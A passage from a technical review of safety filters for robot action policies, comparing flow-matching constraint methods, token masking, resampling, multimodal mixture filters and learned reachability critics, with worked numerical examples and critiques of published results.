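In another Object scenario, their method succeeded in 84% of episodes, with an average episode length of 399 steps. If every success had come within 300 steps, the failures would have had to average 920 steps. Unless the time limit was that long, some successes came after AEGIS would have run out of time. English and colleagues attribute the long episodes mainly to the policy outputting neutral actions when its images were uninformative. A robot that pauses this way and then finishes the task can succeed under a long limit but fail under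 a short one. Longer episodes also leave more time for collisions, so the longer limit favours the method on success rate but not on collision avoidance.

These results don't establish that filtering during generation avoids more collisions than a per-step filter with the same information. The gain in task success is more promising because it is large and appears in all four suites, but its true size is unknown. Running AEGIS with simulator positions and the same time limit would resolve much of this uncertainty. Reporting safe success rates would also help, since the published averages only place them between 64% and 82% for the new method and between 46% and 68% for AEGIS.

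### Constraining only the finished chunk

The robot never executes the intermediate drafts, and *HardFlow* (Li, Alim and Azizan, 2025) argues that they don't need to be safe. Forcing every draft into the safe set rules out unsafe drafts that would have led to better finished samples. But correcting only the finished sample can move it far from anything the model would normally generate.

HardFlow instead steers the whole generation process so that the constraint holds at the end. Solving for all the steering corrections together would mean optimising through repeated calls to the neural network, so it solves a smaller problem at each step. It uses the current draft to predict the finished sample, which in the notation used here is

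$$\hat A = A^\tau - \tau\, v_\theta(A^\tau, o).$$

It then looks for a nearby prediction that satisfies the constraint and works backwards to a draft that would lead to it. The objective can include other goals, such as a smoother path. For an early draft, the prediction is more meaningful to check than the noisy path that English and colleagues check. But the prediction is an average over all the plans still possible. If half of them pass a bottle on the left and half on the right, the average can go through the bottle.

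Li and colleagues prove bounds on the error from solving the smaller problems instead of the full one, which is weaker than proving that every sample is safe. Their experiments cover robot planning, control of physical systems described by differential equations, and image editing, so they don't show how the method would perform on a VLA model.

*SafeFlowMatcher* (2025) generates a path first and corrects it in a second phase. Its evaluation measures how often a path gets stuck locally (the "trap rate") and includes a comparison method that enforces safety throughout sampling.

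### A safe set that tightens during generation

Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, do constrain every draft, but loosely at first. They add an allowance $\varepsilon$ to the barrier function:

$$\tilde h(A, \tau) = h(A) + \varepsilon(\tau), \qquad \varepsilon(0) = 0.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the allowance is large enough for the initial noise to count as safe. It shrinks as generation proceeds, and at $\tau = 0$ only the original constraint $h \ge 0$ remains. At each step, a small barrier program finds the smallest correction that keeps $\tilde h$ non-negative. If it succeeds at every step, the finished sample satisfies the constraint exactly, by induction. The proof covers discrete steps and doesn't require the safe set to be convex. Motor limits don't restrict these corrections, as they do in a physical filter,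 because the corrections change only the sample being generated.

Gadginmath and colleagues argue that most of the correction happens early, when it is easy because the details are not yet settled. But early corrections save effort only if the policy has a safe plan to move to. Suppose, as before, that the policy has learned a single plan, and that this plan ends 30 mm inside an obstacle. The draft starts at the same depth, and the allowance shrinks by 3 mm per step. The first correction is 3 mm, but the network pulls the draft back towards its plan, more strongly as $\tau$ falls, so the step that starts at $\tau$ needs a correction of $3/\tau$ mm. This is 6 mm at $\tau = 0.5$ and 30 mm in the last step, as much as if the filter had waited for the finished chunk.

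Every sample reportedly satisfied its constraints in all the experiments, which included robot manipulation policies. As with the other methods here, the guarantee applies to the generated numbers, not to the arm's actual motion.

Simpler guidance methods add a penalty that pushes samples away from obstacles. Gadginmath and colleagues point out that the penalty makes safe samples more likely but can't guarantee that every sample is safe.

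### One smooth barrier for the whole chunk

A check along the chunk produces one constraint per predicted position, and more if there are several obstacles. *Safe Vision Language Action Models via Barrier Enhanced Flow Matching*, an anonymous project, combines them into a single barrier with a log-sum-exponential function. In its usual form this is

$$B = -\frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa B_i}.$$

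$B$ is never larger than the smallest $B_i$, so keeping $B$ non-negative keeps every predicted position safe. Unlike the plain minimum, $B$ has no sudden change of slope when a different position becomes the most critical one. Using $B$ adds an extra margin of up to $\ln(n)/\kappa$, which is 4.6 mm for ten positions and $\kappa = 500$ per metre.

The project guarantees that a chunk inside the safe set stays there during the rest of denoising. It also claims to bound how far the filtered chunks differ from the policy's usual ones. The same program can limit joint velocities and penalise differences between consecutive commands, so the arm moves more smoothly.

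This is one of the few methods of its kind with results on a real arm. On a small SO-101 arm running π0, more than 150 trials gave these results:

| Method | Safe trials | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| π0 without a filter | 15.0% | 75.0% |
| Barrier filter on the finished output | 68.18% | 68.18% |
| Barrier inside flow matching | 100.0% | 77.41% |

The demonstrated constraints were a plane above the table and a sphere that the robot had to stay out of. Both have simple formulas, so perception played little part. Crossing them did no damage, so the unfiltered policy could often succeed while violating them. With roughly 50 trials per method, the differences in task success could be due to chance. The difference in safety is too large to be chance, but 68% is a poor result for a barrier filter enforcing constraints this simple, so part of the gap may come from the choice of baseline filter.

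### Training with a yes/no collision checker

All these methods need a formula for the distance to the obstacle, or at least its slope. A robot's collision checker often provides only whether a given arm position is collision-free. *Learning Safe Flow-Matching Robot Policies from Binary Feasibility Oracles* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds a safeguard from these yes-or-no results and fine-tunes π0.5 with it.

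The policy outputs a chunk of 20 future joint positions. Generation starts from a safe chunk instead of pure noise. To build this chunk, the method picks a random position near the arm's current one, confirms with the checker that it is safe, and repeats that position 20 times. At each denoising step, the safeguard follows the network's proposed change to each joint position and queries the checker at points along the way. If it finds an unsafe point, it narrows down the boundary by repeated halving and stops just before it. Ma and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that the drafts don't have to be safe to protect the robot, but they keep every draft safe so that the safety of the final chunk follows step by step.

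This correction can only shorten a proposed change, so the network has to learn to propose changes that don't run into obstacles. Ordinary training requires information about how a small change in the network's output affects the corrected output, which a yes/no answer doesn't provide. The method therefore queries pairs of points on opposite sides of the boundary to estimate which way it faces, and uses that estimate to build an approximate training signal.

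In simulation, the arm had to move a bottle past another bottle. Each version ran 30 episodes:

| Version of π0.5 | Success | Safe steps | Time per chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual noise, no safeguard | 13/30 | 78.25% | 0.071 s |
| Start near current position, no safeguard | 0/30 | 94.12% | 0.076 s |
| Safeguard without the boundary signal in training | 8/30 | 100% | 1.808 s |
| Full method | 11/30 | 100% | 1.345 s |

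The safeguard made every step safe, as designed. The differences between 8, 11 and 13 successes are too small to show whether the safeguard reduces success or whether the boundary signal helps. The full method clearly outperforms starting near the current position with no safeguard, which never succeeded.

The method takes 19 times as long as the unfiltered policy. Averaged over the 20 commands, that is 67 ms per command, which is too slow for 20 Hz control, where each command has 50 ms. The checker also had exact information from the simulator, and the guarantee covers only the 20 joint positions, not the motion between them. The method also requires fine-tuning on demonstrations, unlike a filter that an engineer can add to an existing policy.

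### Masking and down-weighting tokens

A policy that generates tokens has no draft to correct, but it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. *SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) intervenes before that choice. The idea comes from language models, where software can block tokens that would break a required format such as JSON.

A motion token can't be judged safe or unsafe on its own, so SafeDec uses a simple model of the robot's movement to predict the next state for each candidate token. It then checks the prediction against a rule written in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for conditions over time. A rule might require the robot to stay out of certain areas, or never to return to a room it has left.

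Masking sets the score of every rule-breaking token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. Suppose "forward" has a probability of 70% and breaks the rule, while "left" has 20% and "right" has 10%. After masking, "left" rises to 67% and "right" to 33%.

Down-weighting uses the robustness $r_i$, a number that is positive when the rule holds and grows with the margin. It changes each token's score $z_i$ to

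$$\tilde z_i = z_i + \beta e^{\alpha r_i}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, and with $\alpha r_i$ equal to −1 for forward and 1 for the other two actions, the probability of forward falls from 70% to 18%, so the robot can still choose it. Kapoor and colleagues consider this useful when the movement model is slightly wrong, because an action that looks unsafe by a small margin may be safe.

They tested three navigation policies in simulated homes, with 200 episodes per condition. For the rule that forbids certain areas, the share of episodes that obeyed the rule and the share that completed the task were:

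| Method | SPOC | Flare | PoliFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 72.0% / 82.5% | 75.5% / 82.0% | 77.0% / 82.5% |
| Replace unsafe choices with a default action | 100% / 72.0% | 100% / 78.5% | 100% / 75.5% |
| Masking | 100% / 72.5% | 100% / 81.0% | 100% / 78.5% |
| Down-weighting | 93.0% / 76.0% | 83.0% / 82.5% | 87.5% / 83.5% |

The second and third rows compare correction after the choice with correction before it, using the same rule and movement model. Masking had higher task success in all nine combinations of policy and rule that Kapoor and colleagues tabulate together, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. The benefit is small, but this comparison is cleaner than the one between AEGIS and the work of English and colleagues. Masking probably does better because it falls back on the policy's next preference, while the other filter substitutes a neutral action such as turning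 in place.

Applying this to a robot arm would be harder, because these navigation policies choose from a short list of complete movements, such as 20 cm forward or a 30° turn. If an arm policy uses separate tokens for the x, y and z parts of a command, no single token determines where the gripper will go. FAST tokens are harder still to check before the chunk is complete, because each one describes part of a compressed chunk.

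### Looking beyond the next action

SafeDec's one-step prediction works for rules that a single step can break, but it can't determine whether the robot will still reach a charger within 60 steps. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) handles rules like this with a second policy designed only to satisfy the rule. For each candidate action, it simulates taking that action and then following the second policy. The action belongs to the allowed set $S$ if the resulting path satisfies the rule.

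They then look for the probability distribution $\pi$ that stays closest to the original $\pi_{\text{FM}}$ while choosing only from $S$. Their measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(a) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{FM}}(a)/Z & a \in S \\ 0 & a \notin S \end{cases} \qquad Z = \sum_{a \in S} \pi_{\text{FM}}(a).$$

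To see why, note that for any $\pi$ restricted to $S$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{FM}}) = D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{FM}}/Z) - \ln Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the other term is zero exactly when $\pi = \pi_{\text{FM}}/Z$. This is the same operation as masking, so masking is the smallest possible change for a given set of allowed actions. Yüksel and Aksaray add a better way to decide which actions belong in the set.

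They prove that the robot will satisfy the rule if the movement model is exact and the second policy can satisfy the rule from the starting position. The second policy's own choice is then always allowed, so the set of allowed choices is never empty.

In one simulated home, the robot had to find a laptop while visiting three regions within 180 steps and avoiding two others. It met the region requirements in all 200 runs of every filtered configuration. Task success fell from 81.5% to 71.5% or 59.0% for SPOC, depending on the second policy, but only from 100% to 99.0% or 95.5% for FLaRe. SPOC learned purely by imitation, while FLaRe was trained further with reinforcement learning, which Yüksel and Aksaray think makes it more robust to unfamiliar states. VLA models that learn mainly from demonstrations may be closer to SPOC in this respect.

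A rule-abiding action can still ruin the task. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*, weight each action by the chance that the same policy, continuing from there, will finish the task safely. In the simplest case, the new probability is proportional to

$$\pi(a) \times P(\text{safe completion} \mid a).$$

If the policy assigns a probability of 70% to forward and 30% to left, but safe completion follows forward in 10% of cases and left in 80%, multiplying the two probabilities for each action gives 0.07 for forward and 0.24 for left. After normalization, left becomes the better choice, with a probability of 77%.

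A robot can't compute these chances exactly while it moves. Nguyen and colleagues therefore approximate them from the current observation and recent history, and only when an alarm indicates that the policy's action may need rechecking. The method then ranks a few candidate actions that are already likely under the policy. Across six simulated settings, average safety cost fell by 1.9% to 57.5%, while task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original policy's. If the alarm misses an action that leads to a dead end, the robot still executes it.

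A low safety cost does not mean that a policy completed its task. In one of the paper's navigation examples, SafeDec's down-weighting had a cost of 3 but ended the episode without reaching the target. The new method reached the target with a cost of 11, and the unmodified policy failed with a cost of 23.

### Access to the model and extra work in every call

Filtering during generation requires access to the model's internals. With flow matching, the engineer has to interrupt the denoising loop, modify the partly denoised chunk and pass it back. With a policy that generates action tokens, the filter needs the scores of all the candidate tokens. If a company offers its model only through a service that returns finished chunks, the company would have to add the filter itself. The method also ties the filter to a particular way of generating actions, whereas a filter on finished commands can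 often stay in place when the policy changes. If a model has been sped up to one or two denoising steps, the network would have little opportunity to adapt the rest of the chunk after a correction.

The filter adds work to every policy call, even when the chunk is safe. With English and colleagues' method, ten solutions at under a millisecond each would add less than 10 ms to a call like the 243 ms one that Park and colleagues measured, not counting the time to move data between processors. The added time depends heavily on the safety test. SafeDec's rule check takes about 0.01 ms per step, while Ma and colleagues' method adds 1.27 seconds.

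Evidence for robot arms is also limited. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) list the limited evidence for safety measures at this stage among the persistent gaps in robot manipulation research. An engineer who already has a working filter on finished commands would therefore accept a closer dependence on the model for a benefit that nobody has yet measured under equal conditions.

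## Filtering a policy that has several distinct plans

Most of the filters described so far correct a single sampled chunk and have no information about the other plans the policy could have returned for the same images. For example, the policy might pass a bottle on the left or on the right. Each of these plans is a mode, a distinct way of doing the task that has substantial probability.

### Where the modes come from

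A network that minimises the squared error of a single output learns the average of the demonstrated actions. If some demonstrations pass a bottle on the left and others on the right, the average goes straight into it. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested such a policy on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 possible routes, and it never succeeded.

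Flow matching avoids the averaging because different starting noise can lead to different modes. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) generated 50 plans from almost the same starting point in a simulated maze, with the safety filter off. Of these, 43 went around one side of a wall and 7 went around the other.

The map from noise to actions is continuous, so some noise values between those for "left" and "right" must lead to the middle. Suppose the two modes are 8 cm apart and the central 6 cm belongs to neither. If one unit of noise can shift the action by at most 60 cm, the middle spans at least 0.1 units of noise, and about 4% of draws land there. A steeper map would send fewer draws there. On the two hardest tasks tested by Datres and colleagues, a flow-matching policy covered all or nearly all of the 16 routes but succeeded only 47%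 and 41% of the time. Roughly half of the noise values sampled between routes led to invalid paths.

### The closest safe command can be an implausible one

In a simplified case, the plan is one number, the sideways position at which the gripper passes. The policy's samples center on −4 cm or +4 cm with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm around each center. An obstacle blocks all positions from −6 to +1 cm.

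If the policy samples −4, the nearest safe positions are −6 (2 cm away) and +1 (5 cm away), so a filter that picks the closest safe command returns −6. That is four standard deviations from the nearest plan, and the policy would go that far left only about once in 60,000 draws. Its behaviour from there is unpredictable. The +4 plan is safe without any correction, and half of all draws land near it, so resampling finds it in two draws on average.

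The standard barrier program can't find it because its objective, $\|u - u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$, measures the distance to one sample and contains no term for how likely the policy is to choose $u$. *FAITH* (2026) makes the related point that minimising the immediate change to an action does not optimise task performance.

A correction towards the better side can also stop short of the plan on that side. If the obstacle extended from −10 to +1 cm, the closest safe position to −4 would be +1. The gripper would then pass on the right, but at the obstacle's edge, which is six standard deviations from the +4 plan.

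Filters that test random candidates instead of solving an optimization program have the same problem if all the candidates come from near the sample. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) picks the safe candidate closest to the nominal action. In two of its three tasks, all 100 candidates are copies of that action with noise added. With 1 cm of noise around −4, about two candidates in 100 would clear the obstacle on the left, and practically none would reach the right. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) found that, in a simulated obstacle-avoidance task, a filter sampling from a single Gaussian intervened more often than one whose sampler could cover several modes.

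### When consecutive chunks choose different sides

Flow-matching training fits each chunk separately from the one before, so a policy can choose left in one call and right in the next. *WarmPrior* (2026) calls this mode switching. *SEAM* (2026) describes the same problem in VLA models and attributes it to starting each chunk from an independent noise sample.

Filtering can make this worse. Suppose the gripper has to move 4 cm to the right to get past an obstacle, and each half-second chunk moves it 2 cm left or right. Another object is immediately to the gripper's left, so the filter cancels any move to the left of the starting position. A policy that always chose right would need two chunks, or one second. A policy that chooses left or right with equal probability for each chunk needs six on average, or three seconds, because the gripper sometimes stays at the start when the filter cancels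 a move and sometimes goes back after getting halfway.

Real policies should do better than this, since the images change as the gripper moves. Once the gripper is clearly on the right, the policy probably becomes more likely to choose the right-hand plan. But a filter that pushes the gripper back towards the middle removes that cue, and the next chunk is again about equally likely to follow either plan.

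Averaging overlapping chunks is a common way to smooth the transitions between them, but the average of −4 and +4 is 0, which is inside the obstacle. Black and colleagues tried averaging on the same two-armed robots they used to test real-time chunking. With 100 ms or more of added delay, the arms oscillated strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

### How many modes robot policies really have

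The standard benchmarks may contain few states with several distinct plans. Datres and colleagues estimated the number of modes in demonstration datasets by grouping the action sequences that followed similar states. LIBERO averaged 1.01 modes per state over 10 actions and 1.03 over 30. A real tissue-grasping task with two ways to grasp averaged 1.47 over 10 actions and 2.27 over 30. The method is a heuristic, but it recovered the correct number of routes in the navigation tasks.

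In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) examined trained policies in deliberately ambiguous situations. In one, a robot pushing a T-shaped block could go round it equally well on either side, but all the sampled plans went the same way. Replacing a random sample with the average of 64 samples lowered success by only 2 to 4 percentage points on three tasks, which would be surprising if the samples formed separate modes. However, these policies each learned a single task, and a VLA model trained on many people's demonstrations may keep more variety.

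The π0.5 version used on SafeLIBERO learned from LIBERO demonstrations, so it may have only one plan in most states. Good results for a "closest safe command" filter on this benchmark are therefore weak evidence of how the filter would behave with a policy that has two plans.

Having several modes can also help a filter, because the policy is more likely to know how to continue from wherever the filter pushes it. *Intervention-Robust VLA* fine-tuned π0.5 and another VLA model, GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task, and ran them on a real arm behind an AEGIS-style filter with an obstacle on the direct path. Some versions learned only from direct motions. For the others, 150 of the demonstrations showed either varied paths without an obstacle in the way, or ways around one (above, left and right). Each condition had 20 trials, and the table shows safe success:

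| Task and model | Direct motions only | Varied paths | Several ways around an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Close drawer, π0.5 | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| Close drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 40% | 70% | 90% |

In the sponge task, safe success also rose as the demonstrations included one, two and then three ways around the obstacle, with the total number of demonstrations held constant. The large gain from varied paths alone suggests that much of the benefit comes from covering more of the workspace rather than from having distinct avoidance plans. The filter was still necessary, since without it 20% to 35% of π0.5's sponge trials ended in a collision even with familiar obstacles.

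### Drawing again

The simplest remedy is to draw several chunks from the policy and execute one that passes a safety check, so the robot only executes motions that the policy proposed. If the filter keeps drawing until a chunk passes, the executed chunk follows the policy's distribution restricted to safe chunks. This distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the policy of any that contains only safe chunks. Token masking produces the same distribution for a single token, but generally not for a chunk of several tokens, because it rescales the probabilities at each token separately.

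The number of draws needed depends on how likely the safe mode is. If it has a probability of 14%, like the rarer route in the maze, the filter needs seven draws on average, and 16 draws miss it 9% of the time. If the obstacle's edge is at +5 instead of +1, the +4 plan itself is slightly blocked and only about one draw in 88 is safe, although moving that plan by 1 cm would clear the obstacle.

A flow-matching policy can encode the images once for all the candidates, so drawing another candidate takes less computation than calling the policy again. The filter also needs a rule for when every candidate fails. *Describe-Then-Act* (2026) allows further rounds of drawing, each of which adds delay. If those also fail, it executes one of the original candidates, so the robot keeps moving without the filter's protection.

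*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tested this remedy under ideal conditions, using an exact copy of the simulator to predict what each chunk would do. An episode counted as unsafe if, for example, the robot pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm, pressed too hard or tilted a carried object too far. When the policy's first chunk would cause a violation, the filter simulated 15 more. If all 16 were unsafe, it also tried two short fallback motions that lifted the gripper out of the way.

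For π0.5, the filter raised the share of safe episodes by 11.5 percentage points on LIBERO-Spatial and by 23.5 points on LIBERO-10, a suite of longer tasks. Task success on LIBERO-10 fell from 88% to 83%. Fallback motions alone achieved most of the safety gain, coming within 0.8 points of the full filter on LIBERO-Spatial and 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. Choosing among the policy's chunks without fallbacks fell short of the full filter by 5.8 and 9.5 points, respectively.

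The reason seems to be that the policy often had no safe alternative. In 43% to 44% of the decisions where the first chunk was unsafe, none of 64 draws was safe. A safe plan with a probability of 5% would appear at least once in 96% of sets of 64 draws, so in most of these situations the policy probably had no safe mode with even that probability. This fits the low mode counts for LIBERO. Drawing again should work better on a task with two real alternatives.

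The simulation took 5 to 8 seconds whenever the first chunk was unsafe, and the robot executes only 0.25 seconds of motion per decision. A real robot would need a faster check, such as a geometric one or a learned model that scores the chunks.

### Staying with the previous plan

Resampling doesn't prevent mode switching if two modes are safe, because each call may return a different one. Several methods therefore make each action chunk consistent with the previous one.

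*Bidirectional Decoding* (Liu, Hamid and colleagues, 2024) draws a batch of chunks and favours those close to the previous decision. It adds a second score that favours chunks resembling the output of a good policy over those resembling a weaker one, so each decision requires samples from two models. On π0.5 with a batch of 16, Black and colleagues measured a delay of about 220 ms for this method, 2.3 times the 97 ms for real-time chunking. An ordinary call took 76 ms on their hardware.

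Other methods change how generation starts. *WarmPrior* replaces pure noise with noise centred on recent actions. A small spread keeps the policy in its current mode, and a larger spread lets it switch. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning garment-folding system, pulls each new chunk towards the old one only during the early denoising steps, so the last steps can correct details. *Execution-Aligned Progressive Noise for Consistent Asynchronous Replanning in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) lists several more methods and adds one that links the starting noise of successive policy calls.

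The trade-off is that the robot reacts more slowly. If a hand blocks the left-hand route after the robot has committed to it, all these methods keep steering the policy back to the left. Liu and colleagues analyse the same trade-off for the number of commands executed per call and conclude that no setting is best everywhere. An engineer could keep the previous plan while it passes the safety check and sample from fresh noise once it fails.

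### Minimising a divergence from the whole distribution

The third remedy is to find the safe motion that is most plausible under the whole policy. An earlier method, *SPoRt* (2025), minimises the KL divergence between the corrected policy and the original at every step, but assumes the policy is a single Gaussian. A single Gaussian fitted to the one-dimensional example would be centred on 0, between the two plans, and the most plausible safe position would be +1, at the edge of the obstacle.

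Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, use a mixture of Gaussians instead. Let $x$ be a whole predicted trajectory. Each of the $M$ modes has a mean trajectory $\mu_m$, a covariance $\Sigma_m$ that describes the spread around it, and a weight $\alpha_m$:

$$P(x) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m).$$

The filter has to output one trajectory $\hat x$. To compare it with $P$, Jun and Joa treat it as a very narrow Gaussian $Q$ centred on $\hat x$ with covariance $\varepsilon I$. The divergence is

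$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = -H(Q) - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln P(x)].$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ depends only on $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't affect the choice of $\hat x$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, the second term becomes $-\ln P(\hat x)$. What remains is to find the safe trajectory with the highest probability density:

$$\min_{x,\,u}\; -\ln \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_m, \Sigma_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = F(x_i, u_i),\;\; x_i \in \mathcal{X},\;\; u_i \in \mathcal{U}.$$

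Here $F$ predicts the next state, $\mathcal{X}$ contains the collision-free states, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains the commands the motors can deliver. The system executes the first command and solves the program again at the next step. In the one-dimensional example, the solution is +4, where the density is about 3,000 times as high as at −6.

The order of $Q$ and $P$ matters because $D_{\text{KL}}(Q\|P)$ penalises trajectories that are unlikely under the policy, while $D_{\text{KL}}(P\|Q)$ would penalise $Q$ for leaving out a mode. A single Gaussian that covers both plans is centred between them.

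Jun and Joa prove that the solution's density under the mixture is at least as high as the best that any single mode achieves on its own. This follows because a mixture is a sum of non-negative terms, but it holds only for the global optimum, and their solver finds local optima. In the example, a solver that starts at −6 would stay there, because every small step to the right enters the obstacle.

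Their second theorem bounds the loss in expected return $J$ caused by filtering:

$$\text{loss in } J \;\le\; \epsilon\,\sqrt{2\bar\delta}\;\cdot\;\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action, and $\bar\delta$ is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the filtered policy $\tilde\pi$ and the original $\pi$. The bound seems too loose to be of much practical use, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ the right-hand side is about 14,000 times $\epsilon\sqrt{\bar\delta}$. Worse, a deterministic filter has infinite KL divergence from any policy with a continuous action distribution, so no finite $\bar\delta$ exists.

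### The parking experiments

Jun and Joa tested the filter on a simulated car that had to reach any of four parking spaces among stationary obstacles. They trained a separate policy for each space and combined the four into a mixture, weighted by a hand-written formula that favours spaces close to the car and straight ahead. In one layout, a wall blocked the side that the weights initially favoured. Each layout had 50 scenarios.

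The comparison included a filter that follows only the most likely mode, and one that filters all four modes separately and picks the result with the highest predicted return. The table gives the number of successful runs:

| Layout and planning horizon | Most likely mode only | Each mode separately | Whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured side blocked, 1 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 48/50 |
| Favoured side blocked, 2 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
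| Open, 1 s | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Open, 2 s | 50/50 | 17/50 | 49/50 |

None of the three filters caused a collision, so the failures were cars that stopped or didn't arrive in time. The benefit is clear in the blocked layout, because the first filter couldn't change sides. But with the 1-second horizon, both alternatives also failed in every open scenario, which suggests that they had problems other than the choice of mode. The filter that handled each mode separately had the same four plans available. Jun and Joa attribute its stops to its scoring, which ignores everything beyond the planning horizon, so a better score might have prevented them.

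With four modes and a 2-second horizon, the mixture filter took about 80 ms per step on a desktop computer, compared with 237 ms and 351 ms for filtering each mode separately in the two layouts. Extra modes add terms to the objective but no new unknowns, so going from one mode to four in the blocked layout raised the time only from 74 to 80 ms. The car received a command every 100 ms, so the average step fits within that interval with about 20 ms to spare.

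### Whether the result carries over to action chunks

The experiments involved no VLA model, robot arm, action chunks or moving obstacles. The objective would apply to an action chunk as well as to a car's path, but the results don't show that the filter would work on chunks.

The first obstacle is estimating the mixture. A flow-matching model returns samples, not weights, means and covariances, so the filter would have to draw many chunks and group them. A mode with a probability of 5% would appear about three times in 64 draws. The motion part of a LIBERO chunk has 60 numbers, so its full covariance matrix has 1,830 separate entries, far too many to estimate from a handful of samples. An engineer would have to assume a simpler form for the matrix, and Jun and Joa list sensitivity to the weights and covariances as an open question.

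At 80 ms, the program would also be too slow for a 50 ms control step. It could run once per chunk, adding its run time to that of the policy call, but it could well take longer for an arm, which has more joints and a more complicated shape than a car. Finding a solution at one step also doesn't guarantee that one exists at the next.

A compromise that would take less computation is to draw a few chunks, correct each one with a chunk-level program like that of Cui and colleagues, and execute the one that needed the smallest correction. In the one-dimensional example, this finds +4 if at least one draw lands on the right, and it still works when the obstacle's edge is at +5. It needs no mixture model, but it requires solving a separate program for each chunk drawn.

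### No VLA filter paper measures mode switching

No published paper on filtering VLA actions appears to measure how often the robot changes plan. Hu et al., Park et al., Agarwal, Wilkinson et al. and Römer et al. report combinations of collisions, task success and time. *Intervention-Robust VLA* varies the number of modes in training but doesn't record which one the robot follows. English et al. plot 100 paths of a point robot around a rectangular obstacle, which shows how paths vary between runs but not whether the robot changes plan during one. Bolla comes closest, reporting that the filter switched to another of the policy's action chunks at least once in 41 of the 46 LIBERO-Spatial episodes it made safe. Those switches may not have been changes of plan, because the new chunk could differ from the old one by only a few millimetres.

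*IntentVLA* (2026) measures disagreement between successive chunks from an unfiltered policy by averaging the distance between the commands they predict for the same moments. Giving the policy recent images as well as the current one reduced this disagreement in all 12 of the paper's deliberately ambiguous tasks. Researchers could use the same measure on a robot with the filter on and off, if the robot calls the policy before it has used up the chunk. If it executes all ten commands, as in Agarwal's tests, successive chunks don't overlap, and researchers would instead have to record on which side of the obstacle each chunk passes.

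## Learned critics and world models as filters

Most of the filters described so far need a formula for the distance between the robot and an obstacle. Such a formula can't prevent a spill when a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by its closed end, because the gripper touches only the bag it is meant to lift. To prevent the spill, a filter has to predict how an action will affect the objects in the scene, using either a simulator or a model learned from data.

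### Scoring whether failure can still be avoided

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a filter for the bag task that uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how this state changes after an action. A small classifier $\ell$, trained on labelled images, outputs a positive number for acceptable states and a negative one for failures.

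The classifier alone reacts too late. When a bottle has tilted past its tipping point but hasn't landed yet, $\ell$ is still positive, although the robot may no longer be able to prevent the fall. The filter therefore learns a reachability value function:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\},$$

where $f$ predicts the next state. $V(s)$ is the lowest value $\ell$ will reach if the robot does its best to avoid failure from now on. If it is negative, failure is unavoidable. The related function $Q(s,a) = \min\{\ell(s), V(f(s,a))\}$ scores a single action. If $Q$ is positive, the robot can still avoid failure after taking that action.

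In one simulated task, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In a recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and the classifier flagged step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 runs, the filter raised the rate of safe success from 64% to 80%.

Reinforcement learning can approximate $V$ if the right-hand side is replaced with $(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s), \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is just below 1. Discounting makes states that lead to distant failures look safe. Suppose $\ell$ is +1 until an object falls and −1 afterwards. A state that leads to an unavoidable fall in $n$ steps then has the value $1 - 2\gamma^n$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is positive from $n = 69$, or about 3.5 seconds at 20 Hz. A bottle falls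 in less time than that, but a slow leak might not be detected in time. Filters usually require $V$ to exceed a small positive threshold, which reduces the problem a little.

For the experiment with the real bag, Nakamura and colleagues trained the world model on 1,300 recorded trajectories, 1,000 of them random motions. Without the filter, a policy that had learned an unsafe grasp often spilled about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled less than 5% in all but one of the runs where anything spilled.

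When the value falls below the threshold, this filter switches to a safety policy that ignores the task. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) reports that smooth corrections, like those of a barrier program, doubled task completion compared with switching. Smooth corrections required a different training method, because the value functions from earlier methods don't work as barrier functions.

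### A filter that takes its constraint in words

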